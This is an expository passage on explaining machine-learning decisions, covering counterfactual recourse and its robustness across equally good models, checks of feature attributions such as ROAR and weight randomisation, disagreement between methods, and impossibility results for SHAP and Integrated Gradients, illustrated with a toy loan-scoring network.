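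Some features cannot change, and others can change in only one direction. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), Ustun, Spangher and Liu let the user list the permitted changes for each feature and fix the immutable ones. They then pass the problem to an integer-programming solver, which finds the best choice among discrete options. The solver can prove that no permitted change will alter the decision, whereas a failed gradient search leaves open whether such a change exists. For example, if the applicant (6, 2) has old defaults on file and cannot improve the repayment score, no income is high enough for approval.

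Ustun and colleagues' method applies to linear classifiers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that solvers of this general type are a thousand to a million times faster than in the early 2000s, although large models remain a challenge.

Changing one feature often changes others. Suppose each extra point of income adds half a point to an applicant's repayment score, because bills are easier to pay. The nearest counterfactual for (2, 2) is (3, 3), which suggests working on both features. But raising income by 2 points leads to (4, 3), and the bank approves the loan without any separate effort on repayment. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore look for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input, using a causal model to predict what else each action will change.

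Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model, because accurate ones are difficult to build and, they argued, some uses of counterfactuals don't need one. If an applicant wants to check the bank's file for mistakes, it makes sense to vary one entry at a time, because a typing error in the income field does not affect the repayment field. A causal model matters more when the counterfactual is used as advice. In another experiment, they explained a network's predictions of diabetes risk. For one woman, the explanation was that her risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. A patient cannot set her insulin level directly, and whatever changes it may also affect her glucose or weight, which the network also uses.

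### Hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), argue that counterfactual explanations rely on hidden assumptions. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world. A person told to raise their repayment score to 3, for example, still doesn't know whether to pay off a loan or close a credit card.

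They also doubt that the training data alone can put different features on a common scale, which is the purpose of dividing by the MAD. In the law-school experiment, the smallest change for one student was to raise an LSAT score from 18.3 to 34.9. This counts as small because LSAT scores vary widely between students, but that variation doesn't measure how hard the change would be for this student.

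A change that helps an applicant get a loan can also affect the rest of their life, as when a better-paid job takes them away from their family. The advice also assumes that the model is monotonic, so that improving a feature never hurts, and that there are only two outcomes. If the bank charges weaker applicants more interest, someone who follows the nearest counterfactual may get the loan on the worst available terms. There are usually many counterfactuals, so whoever chooses which ones to disclose has considerable power over what the applicant does next.

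The last assumption is that the model will stay the same while the applicant acts on the advice.

### Why the nearest answer expires

The input (6, 3) scores exactly 3. If the bank retrains its network and moves the threshold to 3.5, an applicant who has spent a year raising their repayment score from 2 to 3 will be refused again. Nearest counterfactuals generally have this weakness. They lie on the boundary between refusal and approval, because any approved input beyond it is further away. Even a slight shift of the boundary can therefore invalidate them.

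The boundary can shift even if the bank's lending policy does not. Many models can fit the same data almost equally well, forming what researchers call a Rashomon set, and still disagree about individual applicants. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) measured how this disagreement affects recourse. One test used 24 equally good linear models of German credit data and allowed applicants to move a distance of 2, equivalent to changing one feature by two standard deviations. On average, a change within that distance was enough for approval by an individual model in 92.5% of cases. In 64.4% of cases, approval was possible under every model, though possibly by different changes. A single change worked for all 24 models in 57.2% of cases. Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% therefore occurred because some models had no sufficient change within that distance,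 and much less because the models required different changes. With a distance of 5, Jabbari's algorithm found a change that worked for every model in 99.7% of cases.

Satisfying a known set of models doesn't guarantee success with a new one. Jabbari also searched for the smallest change that 12 small neural networks would all accept, then tested it on 50 networks that had played no part in the search. All 50 accepted it in only 0 to 2% of cases, depending on the data set and budget. The smallest change that satisfies 12 networks still lies on the boundary of at least one of them. Jabbari's own algorithm uses the whole budget to raise the lowest score that any of the 12 networks gives. With a budget of 3, its answers satisfied all 50 new networks in 90% of cases on COMPAS data about defendants, but in only 20% on the German credit data. (Each figure comes from just 50 cases.)

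A safety margin makes advice last longer but also makes it harder to follow. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate the Rashomon set of a linear model and calculate the lowest score that any model in it would give the changed input:

lowest score = ordinary score − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

Here x is the changed input, ε is how much worse a model may be than the best one, and H measures how quickly the training error grows as the weights change. The applicant must still reach the threshold after this deduction. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a larger ε always requires a larger change.

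Their experiments on neural networks show how much larger a change can need to be to work reliably across models. On credit data from FICO, a company that produces credit scores, they compared ElliCE with T:Rex, another method designed for robustness. When they retrained the networks with new random seeds, all of ElliCE's counterfactuals still worked, at an average distance of 3.53 from the original input, compared with 83% of T:Rex's, at 3.12. When they deliberately altered the weights to produce more varied models, all of ElliCE's still worked and none of T:Rex's did, but ElliCE's average distance was nearly twice as large, at 5.06 compared with 2.77.

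More durable advice burdens some people more than others. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 experiments on 39 data sets and found that more durable advice tended to steer people towards regions where approved cases dominate the data. These regions usually reflect the majority group's behaviour. On most data sets, more durable advice was also associated with a larger gap between groups in social burden, which is the average effort recourse requires multiplied by the group's refusal rate.

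Ganesh and colleagues object to making applicants bear this burden alone. Developers usually train several models before they choose one, so the bank could choose the model that keeps the most of its earlier advice valid. If a randomly chosen model would approve a particular applicant with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independently chosen models would do so is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 87.5% for p = 0.5 and k = 3. The bank can deploy only one model for everybody, so it can't pick a different model to suit each applicant. Even so, choosing among 10 or 100 models raised the share of advice that remained valid without adding to the disparities between groups. It made little difference where almost none of the advice had remained valid to begin with.

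A bank that chooses its model this way can honour its own advice, but other lenders have no reason to. The applicant (6, 2) may therefore still want to aim for a repayment score above 3 before applying elsewhere.

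## Checking an attribution against the model

Checking a counterfactual example such as (6, 3) takes a single query to see whether the network approves it. An attribution is harder to check, because nobody has an independent record of how much each feature contributed to a score. Practitioners instead run several partial checks, each of which can expose one kind of fault and miss others. It makes sense to start with the checks that don't change the model.

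### Repeat the explanation

LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so the easiest check is to run them again with a new seed. The typical change in a feature's credit between runs shows how much noise the sampling adds. If the credits of two features differ by less than this, their order may be due to sampling.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used the noise floor to judge how much explanations change when a feature is encoded differently but keeps its meaning. The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed, replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people under six versions of the bands. The table gives the typical change in the credit for age as a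 multiple of each method's noise floor.

| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Banding the ages changed KernelSHAP's credit for age by more than the noise floor in all six conditions, but LIME's in only two. Noise may have hidden the effect on LIME, whose credit for age varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's when Patel repeated the same explanation. The result therefore doesn't show that LIME is more robust. A ratio below 1, meaning a change smaller than the noise floor, doesn't rule out an effect either, because Patel compared banded and original ages using the same seed but measured the noise floor between different seeds.

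Patel showed that, for KernelSHAP, using age bands is exactly equivalent to explaining the unchanged model for a person whose age is the midpoint of their band, with the reference people's ages moved to midpoints too. Banding can also change an attribution on the loan network. With (1, 1) as the reference, SHAP gives the applicant (6, 2) credits of 0.5 for income and 0.5 for repayment. Suppose the bank now records repayment in bands 3 points wide and passes the midpoint to the network. The applicant's repayment score of 2 and the reference's 1 both become 1.5, so repayment gets no credit and income keeps its 0.5. The bank refuses the applicant either way. Both attributions are correct, because the network receives different numbers in the two cases.

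An engineer who only checked predictions would have missed most of these changes. The bands changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people kept their class while their SHAP credit for age changed by more than nearly all the changes caused by the seed alone. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same, so the bands matter more to someone who reads the sizes of the credits than to someone who wants a shortlist of features. Patel tested one feature of one data set and no neural network, so these figures won't carry over to other models, but measuring a noise floor takes only a few extra runs on any model.

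Another check is to retrain the model and see whether the attributions change. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models, three of them neural networks, to predict whether a shipment of medicines or other health supplies travels by air rather than by truck or ship. They trained each model 100 times on different random splits of the data. For the first 20 runs, they computed SHAP credits and compared the five features with the largest average credits. The average Jaccard index between two runs was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.38 for a small neural network, or roughly three shared features out of five for the network. SHAP may have described each network correctly. If so, the variation comes from training, and a bank that retrains its network can't assume that last year's explanations still apply.

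Repetition cannot show that an explanation is right. Patel points out that a method which always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable.

### Delete the top-ranked features

If an attribution is faithful, replacing the features it ranks highest should change the output more than replacing randomly chosen features. Balfaqih and Arief tried this on their freight models, which use 47 features. They replaced the top five features in each model's ranking with the features' averages from the training data.

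| Ranking | Average change in predicted probability (percentage points) | Range across the six models | Decisions that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 18.3 | 14.0 to 24.4 | 22.5% |
| LIME | 16.3 | 9.2 to 23.7 | 17.8% |
| Random | 4.7 | 3.5 to 7.2 | 5.2% |

Both methods clearly find features that the models use. Beating a random five features is easy, though, because most of the 47 barely matter to any of the models. The 2-point gap between SHAP and LIME is much smaller than the differences between models, so the test doesn't establish which method is better.

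A deletion test can wrongly reject a correct attribution when either of two features is enough to produce the result. With (4, 4) as the reference, the applicant (2, 2) scores 2 points less, and SHAP gives income and repayment −1 each. Replacing only income gives (4, 2) and replacing only repayment gives (2, 4), both of which still score 2. An auditor who deletes one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, but replacing both raises the score to 4. It is therefore better to delete features cumulatively and plot the score after each deletion than to test them one at a time.

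A deletion test also looks only at the order of the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a measure from Yeh and colleagues, called infidelity, that tests the sizes of the credits:

infidelity = E[ ( I · φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input x, and I · φ is the drop in the score that the attribution φ predicts. The rest is the actual drop. For the applicant (6, 2), the gradient is 0 for income and 1 for repayment. If the change lowers income by 0.5, the gradient correctly predicts no drop. If the change lowers income by 5, the gradient still predicts no drop, but the score falls from 2 to 1. The same attribution is therefore perfect or poor depending on the size of the changes, which the tester chooses.

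Testers also have to choose a replacement value. Of the 47 freight features, 43 are yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the shipment goes to Nigeria, and their averages are fractions that no real shipment has. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the data. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random deletion, so the result did not depend on fractional indicators. But random draws can still produce a shipment marked as going to two countries. Picard and colleagues found that, for images, the choice of replacement can change which attribution method scores best.

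### Remove the features and retrain

All deletion tests face the objection that the output may change because the altered input is off-distribution. A network that has never seen a photograph with grey holes in it may misclassify one wherever the holes are. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, responded with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

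1. Rank the features of every training and test example with the attribution method.
2. Remove the same share of top-ranked features, for example 30%, from every example.
3. Train a new network on the altered data and measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.
4. Repeat this for other shares, and for features ranked at random.

The new network has trained on examples with holes, so holes are no longer unfamiliar input. If accuracy falls much further than with a random ranking, the method has found informative features. On artificial data in which Hooker and colleagues knew the informative features, accuracy stayed level until they began to remove those features. The test takes a lot of computation. They trained five networks for every combination of method and share removed, so comparing five methods at nine shares takes 225 training runs.

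Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR evaluates a series of new models, so it shows which features are important in the data more than which features a particular model uses. Suppose the bank's file contains the repayment score twice and its network uses only the first copy. An attribution that gives all the credit to the first copy is correct. But if the bank removes that copy and retrains, the new network can use the second and do just as well, so ROAR would count the attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed.

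Neighbouring pixels are redundant in much the same way, which affects the results for images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, did much better. The paper's own method came slightly behind Grad-CAM but caught up once the researchers smoothed its maps. Smoothing adds no knowledge of the network, so the improvement must come from the shape of the removed areas. A likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related test. A good ROAR result for a blurry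 map is therefore weak evidence unless a sharper version of the same map does worse for a reason other than its sharpness.

### Randomise the weights

An explanation can also look convincing without depending on the network, like the edge detector's tracing of handwritten digits. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones and explaining the same input again. The explanation should change, because the weights contain what the network has learned. The researchers randomised the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time with the others intact. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

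The same test works on the loan network. Suppose we replace the weights in the last step with random numbers, so that h1 − h2 becomes 0.3h1 + 0.8h2. The gradient for (6, 2) then goes from 0 to 1.1 for income and from 1 to −0.8 for repayment, so it passes because it changes with the weights. A method that reported the applicant's values, 6 and 2, would give the same result both times and fail.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradient values at each ReLU as it passes the gradient back through the network. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed their test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists no published results of the test for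 LIME or KernelSHAP.

Later work questions how much a pass or a failure means. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results can depend on how one randomises the weights. It also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map may then change because it is noisier, not because the method was tracking what the network had learned. When the researchers randomised only the last layer of an image network, the rank correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients maps fell close to zero, so randomising further layers could reveal little more.

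The test's result also depends on how similarity is measured. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its own maps and found them more similar by Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, than by rank correlation. It took the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model relies on, but this conclusion is too strong because a faulty method can also pass. For example, a method that swaps the loan network's two gradients gives income 1 and repayment 0. After randomisation it gives −0.8 and 1.1, so it passes easily because its answer depends entirely on the weights, even though it is wrong about the applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the test necessary but not sufficient, and adds that a result applies to one implementation on one data set, not to a method in general.

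The requirement that an explanation change with the weights has an exception. The two loan networks with different hidden units have different weights but always give the same score, so a correct attribution is the same for both. This exception rarely matters in practice because random weights almost never reproduce a trained network's function.

### Plant a feature that matters

None of these tests compares an attribution with a known right answer, but researchers can create one by building it into the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends a procedure that Bastings and colleagues designed for text classifiers. They add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that appears only in texts of one class, and train the model. They then verify that the model uses the shortcut and check whether the attribution ranks the word near the top. The network that read a handwritten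 digit's label from a corner of the image is another such case.

It is important to check that the classifier uses the shortcut word, because it may not have learned to do so in training, and an attribution that leaves the word out would then be correct. One way to check is to insert the word into texts of the other class and see whether the decision changes.

The result can also depend on the reference. Suppose a bank's network adds 3 points to the score of anyone who applies at a certain branch. The applicant (6, 2) now scores 5 there and gets the loan. If the reference is (4, 4) at another branch, who scores 4, SHAP credits 0 to income, −2 to repayment and 3 to the branch, so it finds the planted feature. But if the reference also applied at the favoured branch, the branch gets 0, because both applicants receive the extra 3 points. An auditor might then blame SHAP for missing the shortcut,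 when the fault lies in the choice of reference.

A simpler version of the test checks the software. Exact SHAP values are easy to calculate for a linear model, so Balfaqih and Arief compared the values from their own KernelSHAP program with the exact values for logistic regression. The two sets of values agreed to within five millionths. This rules out programming errors but not problems that arise only in more complicated models.

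Planted features are usually simple, such as one word or one patch, so a method that finds them may still miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. Developers can also build a model whose explanations conceal what it relies on, and passing this test is little evidence that a method would work on such a model.

### Compare methods

Many practitioners compare several methods and trust the results on which the methods agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and financial firms who all used explanation methods in their work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) often found that the methods disagreed. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against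 it in another. Nearly all of them thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, and they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method gives repayment a score of −0.5, income 0.3, age −0.2 and savings 0.1, while another gives repayment 0.4, savings 0.3, income 0.2 and age −0.1. Each method's features are ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and the first four measures use the top three.

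| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | share of top features that both lists contain | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share that both lists contain with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.4 |
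| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order | 4/6 |

The same two explanations therefore agree fairly well or not at all, depending on the measure. Agreement also depends on how many top features are compared. For models of the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6 in that test.

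Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. On a network that classified news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations settled, so sampling noise is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement.

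Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS network, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad estimate slopes, whereas the other two methods also account for a feature's size or its distance from a reference value.

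Balfaqih and Arief found a similar case when they explained why their models predicted that a shipment of test kits to Nigeria would go by air. For most models, SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive credit and LIME gave it a negative weight. SHAP compared the quantity with those of other shipments, while their version of LIME estimated the effect of a small increase. The loan applicant's repayment score shows how both can be right. Its gradient is 1 because a higher repayment score would raise the network's score. Its SHAP credit compared with (4, 4) is −2 because the applicant's repayment score is lower than the reference's. The two numbers seem contradictory if both are read as measuring whether repayment helps or hurts the applicant.

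*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share their reference, their way of replacing features and their other main choices. It proposes checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their references and replacements, then measuring each method's approximation error with more samples. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks needs further explanation. The argument shows that some apparent failures of the methods are not failures, but practitioners still have to know which question they are asking.

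Many people apparently don't check conflicting explanations against the model. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition can favour a plausible explanation that hides a fault in the model. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them and two used a measure such as faithfulness.

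Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an attribution is right either. With (1, 1) as the reference and all copies weighted equally, LIME and SHAP both give income and repayment 0.5 each, yet a small rise in the applicant's income would change nothing. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks to make explanations agree, by adding a penalty for differences between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in the penalty, rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy, and Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect that the penalty makes them behave more like linear models, for which many methods give similar answers. They say that consensus does not make a model more interpretable, though it does make the choice of method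 less important.

### Report the choices and the results

Readers can judge these checks only if the report of an attribution states what was computed and how. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests a ten-item checklist for this, which it does not present as an agreed standard. The right-hand column shows the checklist completed for the SHAP explanation of the refused loan applicant.

| Item | Entry for the applicant (6, 2) |
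| --- | --- |
| Model and the output explained | two-unit loan network; the score, before the threshold of 3 |
| Features, grouping and display | income and repayment, without bands; signed credits |
| Reference | one approved applicant, (4, 4) |
| Meaning of an absent feature | the reference's value replaces it |
| Path, coalitions or sampling | all four coalitions |
| Axioms | efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity all hold |
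| Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | exact calculation, so no seeds or sampling error |
| Randomisation check | with the last step changed to 0.3h1 + 0.8h2, the credits change from (0, −2) to (2.2, 1.6) |
| Faithfulness and stability | replacing repayment changes the score by 2 and replacing income by 0; changing either feature by 0.1 changes no credit by more than 0.1 |
| Known failure modes | (6, 4) and (4, 2) may be unusual inputs if income and repayment usually rise together |

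For a large network, the seventh item should include the number of samples and the variation between seeds. That information would have warned Patel's readers about LIME. The ninth item asks for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found that the method ranked highest by one measure of faithfulness is often ranked lowest by another. Researchers who try several measures should therefore report all of them, including those on which their preferred method did badly.

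## Conclusions that an attribution does not support

An attribution can pass all these checks and still mislead its reader. People often take a positive credit to mean that raising the feature would raise the score, and a credit of zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, neither conclusion follows from SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

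### Three models of one applicant

Suppose a bank scores applicants only by their existing debt z, in thousands of dollars, and approves at a score of 3. An applicant owes 5, and the reference input owes nothing. The bank might be using any of three models:

A: score = 0.4z

B: score = 0.75z up to z = 4, then falling by 1 for each further unit

C: score = 1 + 0.4 × |z − 2.5|

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Score at 6 | Credit for debt at 5 |
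| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 | 0 |

With only one feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients must both attribute to it the whole difference between the applicant's score and the reference's. Debt therefore gets an attribution of 2 under both A and B. That number doesn't show whether the applicant would have to borrow another $2,500 to get the loan, as under A, or pay off $1,000, as under B.

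Model C is identical to A for every debt above 2.5, so they respond identically to any small change the applicant makes. Debt receives no attribution under C only because C gives the distant reference a higher score than A does. A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute any of these models.

### The theorem

The proof covers every attribution method with two properties:

complete: Σ φj = f(x) − E[f(X)]

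linear: if f(x) = Σ fj(xj), then feature j gets the same credit φj as it would if fj were the whole model

Completeness is familiar from Integrated Gradients. X stands for the reference inputs. Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, with no interactions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Plain gradients and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

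Together, the two properties extend the debt example to inputs with many features. If a model ignores every feature except one, linearity gives that feature the credit it would get alone, and completeness sets this credit at the applicant's score minus the references' average score. Changing how the model scores distant references can therefore give the feature any amount of credit without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant.

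This assumes that some of the references lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Let the null hypothesis be that the score rises with debt near the applicant, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that turns the attribution into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects it, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem states that

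specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Models A and B are enough to prove it for this question. Let p be the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when the credit is 2. The null hypothesis is true of A, and the test keeps it with probability 1 − p, so the specificity is at most 1 − p. The alternative is true of B, and the test accepts it with probability p, so the sensitivity is at most p. The sum of specificity and sensitivity is therefore at most 1, and a coin flip also achieves a sum of 1, with 0.5 for each.

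The theorem is about the worst case, so a rule could be right for nearly every network that banks train and still have no guarantee. The theorem also doesn't show that the credits are miscalculated. A credit of 2 correctly accounts for the score being 2 instead of 0. Someone who knows that the model is linear can also recover its behaviour, since a credit of 2 over a distance of 5 implies a slope of 0.4. The plain gradient also works for sufficiently small changes, because it doesn't depend on the reference. At a debt of 5, the gradient is 0.4 for A and −1 for B.

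Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about average performance for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of Xⁿ over the references lies between 0.5 and 1, the credit and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of models. With n = 2 and references at −0.8 and 0.8, the figure is about 31%. But a single reference at 0.8 meets the same condition and gives only about 2%, so the result seems to need a further assumption, such as references that average 0.

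Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published example of the kind of inference that the theorem shows to be unreliable. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, which compares death rates between treatment groups. This conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the Shapley values alone.

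### Experiments and direct queries

Training might favour networks for which attributions are a good guide, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. For each data set, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. This gave them the correct answers to two questions: whether raising or lowering the feature increases the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

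SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because both questions concern the model's behavior near a single input. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against SHAP, because its software masked groups of pixels while the questions concerned single pixels.

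For the first question, Bilodeau and colleagues treated a high credit as a reason to raise the feature, a rule they chose because it matches published uses of attributions. The rule fails even for a linear model with a positive slope, where everyone below average gets a negative credit although they would gain from raising the feature. The loan applicant (6, 2) gets −2 for repayment when compared with (4, 4), so following the rule would mean making their repayment record worse. The experiments are therefore good evidence against using attributions this way, but they don't show that a more careful reader could learn nothing from the credits.

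Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then put it to the model. Submitting debts of 4 and 6 distinguishes A from B in two queries, and the first also shows that B would approve the loan. If the score can't change faster than L per unit of a feature, then n random queries within a range δ detect a change of size ε with

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost rises exponentially when several features may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten features at a sensitivity of just over 90%. That is affordable for one suspicious watermark on an X-ray, but not for every possible combination of pixels.

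### Features that are irrelevant by logic

A separate criticism is based on sufficiency. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant. For the refusal of (6, 2), the repayment score alone is sufficient and income alone is not, so the repayment score is relevant and income is irrelevant.

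SHAP can reverse this ranking. One of their examples, put in terms of loans, has two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a guarantor and whether they have a job. Everyone with a guarantor scores 1. Among people without a guarantor, those with a job score 1.5 and those without a job score −0.5. The applicant has both a guarantor and a job, and all four combinations are equally common.

| Known features | Average score |
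| --- | --- |
| none | 0.75 |
| guarantor | 1 |
| job | 1.25 |
| both | 1 |

The guarantor adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes after the job, so its SHAP credit, the average of the two, is 0. The job adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes after the guarantor, so its credit is 0.25. Yet the guarantor alone fixes the score at 1, whatever the job. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest SHAP credit in absolute value.

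Whether the job is relevant depends on whether one is explaining the score or the bank's decision. It is irrelevant to the exact score of 1. But if the bank approves every score of 1 or more, having a job is also sufficient for approval, so both features are relevant to the decision.

In *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), the same three researchers blame the payoff that SHAP uses, and not Shapley's formula. They keep the formula and replace the average score with

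v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

These corrected scores are 0 for every irrelevant feature and above 0 for every relevant one. They also work for classes that have no natural numerical value. For the loan network's decisions, they are as follows:

| Applicant | Decision | What is sufficient | Corrected scores (income, repayment) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 2) | refused | repayment alone | 0, 1 |
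| (2, 2) | refused | either feature alone | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (4, 4) | approved | only both together | 0.5, 0.5 |

The first row is a better guide to the refusal than SHAP's equal credits in the comparison with (1, 1), and it needs no reference input. The other two rows show that the corrected scores lose information too, because they don't distinguish features that are each enough alone from features that are enough only together. The corrected scores also don't show how far the repayment score has to rise.

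The corrected scores are hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Any score that respects relevance has the same problem. The program nuSHAP therefore estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so a set of features that passes could still fail on an input outside the sample.

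Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top features. They report "essentially no correlation". The average overlap of 0.0 on the handwritten digits fits that description, but the 0.84 on the small iris data set does not. A low overlap shows only that the two programs rank features differently, as one would expect from programs that measure different things.

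Defenders of SHAP can object that such examples are contrived. *The Explanation Game* (2025) acknowledges that the values in its decision tree were chosen so that the influential features would get no credit. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) says the early examples could be criticized because they might be rare cases and because they treated class labels as numbers. Létoffé and colleagues answer the second criticism with models whose real-valued output changes continuously with the inputs, and SHAP still gives the relevant feature no credit. These models show that the fault isn't limited to class labels, but they don't show how often it occurs in trained networks.

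Létoffé and colleagues quote another defender of SHAP, who admits that it has limitations but cites discoveries in science, engineering and business made with its help. They reply that SHAP's popularity cannot show that it is rigorous. They also reject the suggestion that experts in the field should check its results, because such checks are error-prone for complex models.

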